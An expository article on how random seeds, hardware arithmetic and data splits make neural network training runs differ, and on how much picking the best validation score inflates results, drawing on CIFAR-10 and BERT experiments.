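# How well validation performance predicts test performance when neural network training is random

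## How a model is chosen and where chance enters

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Parts of the procedure are random, so training twice on the same data produces two different networks, usually with different scores. Researchers therefore usually train several networks, or save one network at several points during its training, and keep the one that scores highest on the validation set, a group of examples not used in training. They hope that this network will also do best on new data, which they approximate with another separate group of examples, the test set. Whether it does depends on how much the networks really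 differ, how many validation examples there are, how many networks are compared, and whether the new data come from the same source as the validation data.

### One classifier and three sets of images

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) used it to train ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, one hundred times. They split the images at random, with an even mix of classes, into 45,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, and used the same split in every run.

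The algorithm uses only the training images to adjust the weights. It takes them in batches of 128, adjusts the weights after each batch, and passes through the whole set 200 times, for a total of roughly 70,000 adjustments. A high score on these images is weak evidence that the network will do well on new ones, since it can fit accidental features of the training set.

The 5,000 validation images are for comparing networks, usually by accuracy, which is the share of images a network classifies correctly. Each additional correct answer raises accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, so a network that leads by 0.2 points has classified ten more images correctly.

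The 10,000 test images are used only to measure the chosen network once the choice is final. They must play no part in choosing, because a score used to choose a network is no longer a fair measurement of it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) describes training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random choices. The average test accuracy was 94.42%, but some of the networks exceeded 95%, which means over a tenth fewer errors. A researcher who picked one of these by its test score could report 95%, but would have no unused images left to check whether the figure was luck. The validation winner's validation score is too high for the same reason (the excess is its selection inflation), which is why a second, untouched set is necessary. Some papers call the test set a "validation" set, so a reader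 has to find out whether anyone used the scores to choose.

### Runs, checkpoints and configurations

Candidates, the networks from which one is selected, come in three kinds. The simplest are runs (complete trainings) that differ only in their seed. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the starting number that fixes the random choices in a run. Coakley and Gundersen's hundred ResNet20 runs had a mean test accuracy of 91.19%, with 1.18 points between the worst and the best. The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and gives the typical distance from the mean in the original units, which was 0.22 points for these runs.

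Practitioners do treat the seed as something to choose. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that researchers should tune it like any other hyperparameter, a setting they fix before training begins. He focuses on large pretrained language networks, which are sensitive to their seeds. He also examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in ways he considers risky, such as fixing a single seed for replicability.

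A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of a run. Saving ResNet20 after every pass through the training images would give 200 candidates from one run. Neighbouring checkpoints are closely related because only about 350 weight adjustments separate them.

A configuration is everything that defines a training procedure except the seed, including the data set, the design of the network and the hyperparameters. When Coakley and Gundersen had no published settings for their image classifiers, they searched over four learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment), four batch sizes and two optimisers (rules for turning errors into adjustments). A full grid of these has 32 configurations. A researcher who trained each one with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of 200 passes through the training data would have 32,000 candidates, more than six for every image in the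 validation set.

Configurations are harder to compare than finished networks because a configuration's score varies with the seed. A researcher who trains each configuration once cannot tell whether a high score comes from good settings or a lucky seed. The search for a configuration adds further randomness. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) repeated whole hyperparameter searches 20 times with all the randomness inside training held fixed. The final scores varied about as much, on average, as they did when only the starting weights changed.

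### Where the randomness comes from

Training starts from initial weights that are usually drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The algorithm also shuffles the training images before each pass through them. Augmentation randomly alters the images, for instance by flipping or cropping them, so that the network trains on more varied images than the training set contains. Many networks also use dropout, which sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random during training to discourage it from fitting accidental patterns in the data.

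Hardware arithmetic is a less obvious source of randomness. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 when computed from left to right. If the computer first adds the 1 to −100,000,000, rounding removes the 1 and the total is 0. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that the result depends on the order in which the processor combines them.

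The seed does not control this last source of variation. The same seed may give different results on different processors or under different releases of the software, according to *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch. Researchers can often switch this variation off. Coakley and Gundersen forced their software to use deterministic routines, so their 0.22 points reflect the seed alone. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, avoided graphics processors and found no variation in 50 repeats with the same seeds.

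The division of the data into sets is also random, and it often matters more than anything inside training. Raste and colleagues varied the seeds for the division and for training separately, and found that the division affected test scores more. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that drawing a new sample of data caused the most variance, and that starting weights generally caused less than half as much. When all the candidates share one division, as the ResNet20 runs do, the division still affects which of them scores highest, although it can't be the reason the networks differ.

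### The one-bit experiment

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured the effect of each source of randomness inside training separately. For each source, they trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 over 100 runs, varying only that source, and took the standard deviation of test accuracy. Each source alone produced nearly as much variation as all of them together, whereas it would have produced only a fraction of the total if their effects simply added up.

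They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed only the last bit of one stored weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After one pass through the training images, the accuracies of the altered and unaltered networks differed by 0.18 points, after two passes by 2.33, and after three by 10.42. The gap narrowed later in training, and the networks finished at 90.12% and 90.0%. Over 100 runs, each with a different one-bit change, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source varied.

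Training amplifies even tiny disturbances to the weights, whatever their source. Linear models, which have no intermediate layers, are an exception. They ended with exactly the same test predictions after a one-bit change. Adding a single layer brought the instability back.

Later work has confirmed the amplification and found limits to it. When Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the small change had clearly less effect than a new seed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single weight early in training reliably sends otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but that this sensitivity fades rapidly as training proceeds. Summers and Dinneen had still seen nearly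 full variation when they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes. I think the two results are compatible only because Kwok and colleagues made one disturbance and then removed all other randomness, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end.

Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of final loss, a measure of prediction error, for a language model with 300 million weights. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) reports the standard deviation of FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for image generators. The table lists these figures beside Summers and Dinneen's. The units differ between columns, so only values in the same column can be compared.

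| What varied between runs | Image classifier (accuracy, points) | Language model (loss) | Image generator (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.26 | 0.0082 | 0.438 |
| Starting weights only | 0.23 | 0.0076 | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.25 | 0.0072 | 0.221 |
| Hardware arithmetic only | 0.22 | not measured | 0.047 |

The language model fits the 2021 pattern, although each of its figures comes from five runs and is uncertain by about a third. The image generator does not fit the pattern. Hardware arithmetic alone made its weights differ between runs by 5 to 6% of their overall size, but the scores barely differed. Small disturbances can therefore produce different networks without producing the full spread in scores.

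### How far a seed can move a score

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, the best-known search for lucky seeds, Picard (2021) asked whether some seeds give radically better or worse results than others. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. A gap of 1.82 points would have passed for a real advance in computer vision at the time. Longer training did not remove the spread. Over 500 runs of twice the length, accuracy averaged 90.70% with a standard deviation of 0.20 points.

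For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Picard started from three pretrained networks and trained each further with 50 seeds. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, and the gaps between the best and worst seeds were just under 0.5. He expected these figures to understate the variation, because all the runs from a given pretrained network began with the same weights except in the last layer. He also acknowledged that his CIFAR-10 networks were much less accurate than the best at the time, and that stronger ones might vary less.

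Newer measurements show no simple decline in the spread between runs as networks get larger. Among Coakley and Gundersen's CIFAR-10 classifiers, the 110-layer ResNet had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, but the 56-layer version had 0.61, and its best and worst runs were 3.19 points apart. These spreads alone are not enough to tell whether the top run is a better network. It may have a higher underlying accuracy, meaning its expected accuracy over the whole population of images from which the test set was drawn, or it may rank first because of evaluation noise, the error that comes from scoring it on a finite sample.

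### Level, ranking and choice

People use validation scores to estimate the test score, to rank the candidate networks, and to pick a good one. In the first use, a network that scores 91% on validation is expected to score about 91% on the test. A set of scores can work for one purpose and fail for another, as two invented cases with three networks each show.

| Network | Case 1: validation | Case 1: test | Case 2: validation | Case 2: test |
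|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 86% | 92% | 88% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| C | 89% | 84% | 88% | 90% |

In case 1, every validation score is five points higher than the test score, perhaps because the test pictures come from a worse camera (a distribution shift). A customer promised 91% accuracy would get only 86%. But both sets of scores rank the networks in the same order, so network A is still the right pick.

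In case 2 the average is 90% on both sets, so the validation scores estimate the average test score exactly. A again has the highest validation score but the lowest test score of the three. Choosing A instead of B lowers the test score by four points, and this loss is the regret of the choice.

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 in case 1 and −0.5 in case 2. Adding the same amount to every score in one set doesn't change the correlation, so it is better suited to ranking networks than to predicting how accurate a network will be.

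Even a high correlation between validation and test scores does not guarantee a good pick. Suppose a researcher tries twenty configurations, of which fifteen train badly and score anywhere from 20% to 60%, while five score within half a point of one another near 91%. Validation scores will easily separate the failures from the successes, and their correlation with test scores will be close to 1. The pick among the top five may still be little better than random, though it can lose at most half a point if their test scores are as close together. A good pick is also possible when the correlation is low, because validation scores can misorder all the other candidates and still rank the best one first, which is enough for someone who will use only one network.

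## Lucky runs and better runs

Suppose a researcher trains one configuration with two seeds, and the runs score 91.4% and 91.0% on a validation set. If both networks have an accuracy of 91.2% over the whole population of images, the 0.4-point gap comes entirely from evaluation noise, and the researcher gains no accuracy by keeping the higher-scoring network.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) also splits scores into underlying accuracy and noise. It states that a choice between two candidates carries over from one set to another only if the difference in their underlying accuracy is larger than the difference in their noise on both sets.

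Some evaluation noise is harmless. A validation set with unusually many blurred pictures lowers every run's score by about the same amount, so the runs stay in the same order. A worse network can rank first only when the noise differs between runs.

### One test set, split in half

Jordan tested whether lucky seeds produce better networks. He trained his nine-layer CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths and collected the test answers from every run. The shortest length was zero passes through the training images, so those networks kept their random starting weights and did no better than guessing on average.

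| Passes through the training images | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

He then split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, using the first as a validation set and the second as a test set. Both halves come from the same source, so a network with higher underlying accuracy should tend to do better on both, whereas one that was merely lucky on the validation half should be average on the test half.

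After short training, a run's scores on the two halves were strongly correlated. After 64 passes, the correlation had almost disappeared. Of the 60,000 runs, the one that scored highest on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, or one image in 5,000.

Jordan concludes that retraining this network many times to find a good seed would be useless. The chosen run would score higher than the others on the images used to choose it, but would have practically the same accuracy as them on new images.

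### Independent errors

To see why equally good networks get different scores, Jordan looked at individual images. After 64 passes, 36.2% of the runs classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If success on one image were independent of success on the other, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference well within chance. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

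Errors on different images are therefore almost independent across runs. They behave like separate coin tosses, one per image, with a bias that depends on how hard the image is. If a share e of runs misclassify an image, that image contributes e(1 − e) to the variance between runs. The contribution is zero when every run gets the image right or every run gets it wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the runs get it wrong. The variance of test accuracy is the sum of these contributions divided by n², where n is the number of images.

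For the 64-pass runs, this calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149, so coin tosses account for nearly all of the spread. For the 4-pass runs, the calculation gives only 0.22 points, against a measured 0.56, so something else must make those networks differ.

A more familiar formula for the noise in a score, p(1 − p)/n with p as the accuracy, gives a variance between the 64-pass runs that is about 2.5 times too large, because it treats every image as equally hard. The formula estimates reasonably well how far one network's score may be from its underlying accuracy, but much of that distance comes from the difficulty of the particular test set, which shifts all the runs together.

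### Measuring the real spread

The gap between the measured spread and the coin-toss spread can be turned into an estimate of how much the networks really differ. If some runs are better than others, they are right more often on many images at once, so their errors rise and fall together. Jordan proves that the average covariance (the tendency to vary together) of the errors on two randomly drawn examples equals the variance of underlying accuracy. To estimate that variance, one removes the coin-toss part from the measured variance:

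variance of underlying accuracy ≈ n/(n − 1) × (V − I)

V is the variance of test accuracy across runs, and I is the variance that independent errors would produce. The factor n/(n − 1) is a small correction, equal to 1.0001 for 10,000 images. The estimator is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many test sets. To use it, a researcher needs the total scores and a record of which examples each run got wrong.

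After 64 passes, V is 0.149² = 0.0222 and I is 0.145² = 0.0210. The difference is 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.034 points. Jordan gets 0.033 from unrounded values. The test scores therefore have a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but the networks' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, or about three images in 10,000. The variance of the test scores is about twenty times the variance of the underlying accuracy. After 4 passes, the underlying standard deviation is 0.52 points, so most of the spread at that stage comes from real differences between the networks.

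This result depends on the learning rate as well as on long training. The 64-pass runs used a learning rate of 0.5, which gave the highest average accuracy and the smallest spread. When Jordan doubled it, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of underlying accuracy rose fivefold. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not make runs differ in quality. He also found a small spread in underlying accuracy, 0.034 points, for networks trained and tested on ImageNet, though the same networks differed much more on images from other sources.

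Even on CIFAR-10, some standard networks seem less stable. Coakley and Gundersen's 56-layer network had a standard deviation of 0.61 points between seeds. If it misclassified a tenth of 10,000 test images, the binomial formula, which overestimates the noise here, would give only 0.30 points. Most of the network's spread must therefore reflect real differences between runs.

### Why equally good networks disagree

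Jordan traces the noise to a property called class-wise calibration, which *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) defines for a training procedure as a whole. If we train many networks to tell cats from dogs, the procedure is calibrated if, among the pictures that 30% of the networks label "cat", 30% show cats, and if the same holds for every other percentage and for dogs. Trained networks approximately satisfy this condition.

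In a task with two classes, calibration determines how much predictions vary between runs. For example, among the pictures that 30% of runs label "cat", calibration means that 30% are cats. A run labels these pictures "cat" 30% of the time and is wrong on 70% of those, which adds 21% to the error rate. It labels them "dog" 70% of the time and is wrong on 30% of those, which adds another 21%, for a total error rate of 42%. The variance between runs on each picture is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, half the error rate.

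The same happens for any share q: the error rate is 2q(1 − q) and the variance is q(1 − q). Averaged over the whole task, the variance per example is half the error rate. On a test set of n examples, the variance of the score between runs is therefore

err/(2n)

plus almost all of the variance in underlying accuracy, if there is any. A network that errs on 10% of cases, tested on 1,000 examples, has a variance of 0.10/2,000 = 0.00005. The square root is 0.0071, or about 0.7 points. Two equally good runs will typically differ by about a point, since both scores carry noise. Four times as many examples would halve these figures.

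Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. It fit the measured variances with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The squared errors of the familiar formula were 70 times larger on average. With more than two classes, calibration gives only a minimum for the variance, which is err/(nk) for k classes. For the 64-pass network, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, half the actual value.

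Calibration also implies that two runs disagree on as many examples as each gets wrong. In Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment, the networks misclassified about 10% of the test images and pairs with different seeds disagreed on 10.7%, which fits this well. Runs of equal quality make different mistakes, and a finite test set will contain more of one run's mistakes than another's.

### The reliability ratio

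The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in candidates' scores that comes from differences in underlying accuracy. It is 1 if the scores contain no noise and 0 if all the candidates are equally good.

When Jordan's 64-pass runs are scored on a half of 5,000 images, the noise variance is double its value for the full set, or 2 × 0.0210 = 0.042. The underlying variance stays at 0.033², or 0.0011. Real differences between runs therefore account for 0.0011/(0.0011 + 0.042), or about 0.025, of the variance in scores. For the 4-pass runs, the same calculation gives 0.74.

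When two sets have the same size and source, the ratio is also the expected correlation between scores on them. It also estimates what fraction of a run's lead over the average will remain on new images. For example, a 64-pass run that beats the average by 0.4 points on the first half should beat it by only about 0.01 points on new images.

The ratio of 0.025 somewhat underestimates the lead Jordan measured when he split the test set. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of runs scored about 0.26 points above average on the first half, and that ratio would put them 0.007 points above average on the second. They were 0.02 points above average, which corresponds to a ratio closer to 0.08. Either ratio is too small to justify retraining.

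The reliability ratio depends on both the group of candidates and the set of examples. It is higher when the validation set is larger or the candidates differ more. For the 64-pass runs, reaching a ratio of one half would take about 190,000 validation images, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images in total.

### BERT-base and BERT-large

Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained network further on a specific task, can be far less stable than training an image classifier from scratch. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, comes in two sizes, and Jordan fine-tuned each 1,000 times on MRPC. In this task the network decides whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing. MRPC has 3,668 training pairs, 407 validation pairs and 1,725 test pairs.

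The smaller network, BERT-base, behaved like the fully trained image classifier. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. BERT-large's test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between runs, and its validation and test scores were clearly correlated.

The table compares these results with the CIFAR-10 results. The reliability ratios follow from Jordan's standard deviations if we assume that noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

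| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Standard deviation of underlying accuracy (points) | Examples used for choosing | Reliability ratio on those examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 5,000 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5,000 | 0.025 |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 407 | 0.02 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 407 | 0.60 |

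Across training runs, BERT-large's test accuracy has almost eight times the variance of BERT-base's, and its underlying accuracy has about a hundred times the variance. Test scores alone would show that BERT-large is less stable, but not that nearly all of its spread comes from real differences between runs, while nearly all of BERT-base's is noise.

### Should researchers tune the seed?

Researchers were already keeping the best of several seeds when BERT appeared. Fregonara and colleagues note that BERT's developers restarted fine-tuning several times on the smaller tasks and kept the run with the best validation score. Bethard found that 12 of the 85 papers he examined chose a model this way, and he considers the practice safe.

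He starts from the premise that the seed is a hyperparameter like the learning rate. Jordan does not dispute this and describes his own experiment as an attempt to tune the seed.

The next premise is that researchers who leave a hyperparameter untuned will underestimate what a network can do. This holds for the learning rate because a better rate raises the underlying accuracy of most runs that use it. Nearby rates also give similar results, so researchers can use each result to choose which rate to try next. One seed's result doesn't help them choose another seed. Bethard accepts that nobody can explain why one seed should beat another, and he recommends trying several at random. Whether that helps depends on whether seeds change underlying accuracy, and they hardly do when the training procedure is stable.

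Bethard therefore needs evidence that choosing among seeds works, and he relies on *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* by Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020). They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. One seed set the starting weights of the final layer, which holds only 0.0006% of the network's weights, and the other set the order of the training data. On each of three small tasks, they tried all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind. On a larger task, they tried all 225 combinations of 15 seeds of each kind.

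The best BERT runs beat published results for the same network. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the best validation score was 77.3%, compared with 70.4% previously. On MRPC it was 91.4, compared with 90.7 previously, and that score also put BERT ahead of several newer networks.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because Dodge and colleagues measured them on the same validation sets they used to choose the winners. The sets were small, with 277 examples for RTE and 409 for MRPC. Jordan's figures for BERT-large imply noise of about 1.7 points on a set the size of MRPC's. The gain on MRPC was 0.7 points (on a slightly different measure), less than half of that noise, and the winner was chosen over hundreds of other runs. Dodge and colleagues also scored each network up to ten times per pass through the training data, and the best score rose with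 the number of evaluations. They report no test scores for the winners, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gains would carry over to new data.

They do have stronger evidence that some seeds are better than others. Because they combined every seed for the starting weights with every data order, they could average over many runs that shared a seed. They compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task and found p-values below 0.05 in all eight cases. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two seeds were equally good. But they picked the two extremes after seeing the results. Among 25 equally good seeds, the best and worst would typically differ enough to give a p-value of about 0.005. Five of the eight p-values, between 0.003 and 0.033, are therefore roughly what chance would produce. The smallest, two in a million for starting weights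 on MRPC, is much harder to attribute to chance. One set of starting weights also ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

So the seed does matter for BERT-large, and this seems to be mainly because some runs fail. On the three small tasks, some networks ended up about as accurate as always giving the most common answer. With the worst seeds on MRPC and RTE, most runs failed. A failed run is easy to detect with a validation set of a few hundred examples, and Dodge and colleagues could often spot one during the first pass through the data. It is much less clear that a validation set of that size can be used to identify the best of the successful runs.

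Jordan agrees that retraining is worthwhile for BERT-large, but writes that any gain for BERT-base would only be overfitting to the validation set. Knowing the variance in underlying accuracy largely settles the dispute. Choosing a seed improves the network when that variance is large compared with the noise. When it is small, the researcher spends compute on extra runs and gets an inflated validation score, though the chosen network should be no worse than a random one. Bethard's general rule that researchers should always tune the seed is broader than his evidence supports, but Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, still cite the seven-point validation gain as a sign of how important it is to tune over the seed.

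Choosing the seed with the best validation result can also improve test performance only slightly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that use the internal activity of Google's Gemini language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, a weighted error rate. Compared with using the seed with the median validation loss, this lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, but by only 0.003 for the median design. Switching from a simple design to the best one lowered it by 0.039. The validation and test data were deliberately different, which may partly explain the small gain from choosing seeds.

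Tuning seeds raises a separate problem when the goal is a good configuration that other people will run with their own seeds. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) illustrates this with a program for solving logic problems. The researchers tuned the program's settings on a single problem, so only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. Tuning with one seed quickly produced the best results on that seed, but those results did not carry over to other seeds. Someone who keeps the finished network avoids this problem because nobody has to run the training again.

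### Fine-tuned language models in 2026

Jordan's stable results come from image classifiers and a fairly small language network. Results from recent experiments with much larger language models have been less stable, like those from BERT-large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and methods, they trained one configuration with three seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured.

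They put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, roughly half of the variation between seeds. Such a margin normally covers 95% of cases, so the standard deviation is about 1.7 points. The three scores had a standard deviation of 4.4, which is too large for noise alone to explain if the networks were equally good. The 1.7 points even overstate the noise in this comparison, because they include the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set of questions. All three runs were tested on the same questions, so that luck moves their scores together. If the full 1.7 points are counted as noise, the reliability ratio is about 0.85.

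The pattern of errors also suggests real differences between runs. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the question asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. In one model, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements it labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Independent errors would be unlikely to change so many answers in the same way, but a difference in underlying accuracy could.

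Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, though even the lower end is above 1.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tested seeds properly on only one configuration. Their model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each word, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They suspect that this design may amplify the effect of the seed, but they didn't test an ordinary network. Two of the three scores are almost identical, so the seed may matter mainly by making an occasional run fail. A validation set would then help reject the run that scored 68.7, but not choose between the runs that scored 76.2 and 76.4.

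In other recent language-model results, the differences between seeds range from extreme to mild. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of one training method with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on 500 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a score on 500 problems can't exceed about 2.2 points, so the run that scored 31.1% was certainly worse than the other two. Changing only the seed that controls how a finished model words its answers typically moved the score by about 0.6 points.

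*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.62 to 0.97 points on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text. The 95% interval for a single run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a sampling error of 0.4 to 0.5 points. Some of the variation between seeds therefore probably reflects real differences between the runs, but three seeds are too few to say how much. One further run failed outright.

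Training a language model from scratch may vary less between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and finds that training is highly consistent apart from a few outliers.

Training runs of an image generator can have real differences in quality without any one run being best for every use. Dufour and colleagues trained a generator with 25 seeds and drew ten sets of images from each. Retraining changed the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same generator, which gives a reliability ratio of about 0.9. Generating ten times as many images per run would reduce the noise but not the differences between seeds. However, the ranking of seeds depended on the guidance setting, which controls how closely a generator follows the requested category. When the researchers tuned this setting separately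 for each run, the spread between seeds halved and different seeds scored best.

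## What picking the highest validation score does

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks that all have an underlying accuracy of exactly 94%. Their scores on 5,000 validation images will scatter around 94%, because each network gets different images wrong, and the highest might be 94.5%. On new data, the network with that score will average 94%, like the other 99. Each score is an unbiased measurement on its own, and the top one is too high only because the researcher picked it for being high. This excess, half a percentage point here, is the score's selection inflation.

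### The size of the winner's lead

To calculate the inflation, we treat each candidate's validation score as the sum of the group average, the candidate's real advantage over that average, and its evaluation noise. We assume that the real advantages and the noise are independent and normally distributed. We write σ for the standard deviation of the scores and r for the reliability ratio.

The highest of K scores is, on average, σ × m(K) above the group's average, where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m(K) is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

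Only part of this lead is real. Under these assumptions, a candidate that scores one point above the average has an expected real advantage of r points. The researcher looks at nothing but the scores when choosing, so the same holds for the winner:

validation lead = σ × m(K)

true lead = r × σ × m(K)

selection inflation = (1 − r) × σ × m(K)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive this result for language models and note that animal breeders call it the breeder's equation. When a breeder selects the best animals, their offspring inherit only the heritable share of the parents' advantage.

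Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, scored on half of the test set, had a σ of about 0.208 points and a reliability ratio of about 0.025. The best of 100 such runs should score 0.208 × 2.51, or 0.52 points, above the average, a lead of 26 images out of 5,000. Its true lead should be 0.013 points, about one image in 8,000. Even with the ratio of 0.08 estimated by comparing the two halves, the true lead would be only 0.04 points. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs and for his briefly trained networks, which really did differ in quality.

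| Runs compared | m(K) | 64 passes: validation lead (points) | 64 passes: true lead | 4 passes: validation lead | 4 passes: true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.39 | 0.010 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.52 | 0.013 | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.67 | 0.017 | 1.96 | 1.45 |

The briefly trained networks have noisier validation scores, but most of the winner's lead reflects a real difference between networks. With 100 runs, the winner's score is therefore inflated by only 0.40 points, compared with 0.51 for the fully trained networks.

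The lead grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by 29% when the number of runs goes from 100 to 1,000. Ten times as many validation examples would cut the standard deviation of the noise by about two thirds. Enlarging the validation set therefore reduces inflation more than trying fewer candidates does.

The true lead in this calculation is never negative, so choosing the winner is on average at least as good as choosing at random. This guarantee no longer holds when a search keeps replacing its current best candidate with new ones that are typically worse. Hu and Tang work out the extreme case, in which every proposal is slightly worse than the version it would replace. Eventually, noise makes a proposal score higher than the current version, and the search accepts it. If each round uses fresh examples, this happens repeatedly, and the search records a gain each time while real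 performance falls.

### Which candidates count

K has to include everything the researcher tried, but published counts often leave some of it out. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who apply machine learning commonly try different ways of preparing their data, such as different ways of filling in missing values, without realising that this is also tuning. A researcher who informally compares five ways of preparing the data and then reports a search over 20 configurations has tried more than 20 candidates.

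Picking the highest validation score inflates it less when the candidates resemble one another. Networks that make mostly the same mistakes share most of the noise in their scores, and shared noise does not change their order. Hu and Tang therefore separate the noise into a part common to all candidates and a part specific to each, and only the specific part enters σ and r. They estimate its variance from pairs of candidates. If exactly one of the two is right on a fraction d of n examples, the variance is about d/(2n).

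For Jordan's fully trained runs, d is about 4%, which gives the noise of 0.2 points used above. If the candidates were instead closely related checkpoints with d equal to 1%, the specific noise on 5,000 images would have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The score of the highest-scoring of 100 equally good checkpoints would then be inflated by 0.25 points instead of 0.51. The choice would not necessarily be more reliable, because closely related candidates probably also differ less in real quality.

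The formula also works only if scores roughly follow a bell curve. Some of Hu and Tang's candidates were catastrophically bad, which made the formula overestimate how much of the winner's lead was real. Its predictions of that share were off by 0.064 on average. When they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of real differences, the average error fell to 0.034.

### When a better score means a worse model

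Cawley and Talbot (2010) give the classic account of this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They split the error of a selection score into bias (how far off it is on average) and variance (how much it changes from one sample of data to another). They argue that low variance is at least as important as low bias. A bias shared by all the candidates doesn't change their order, but random errors of three points in either direction can put the wrong one first.

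They demonstrated this with kernel ridge regression, a method that classifies a new example by its similarity to the training examples. Like a neural network, it has hyperparameters that the user must choose. They used artificial data with two classes so they could measure the true error by generating as many new examples as they liked.

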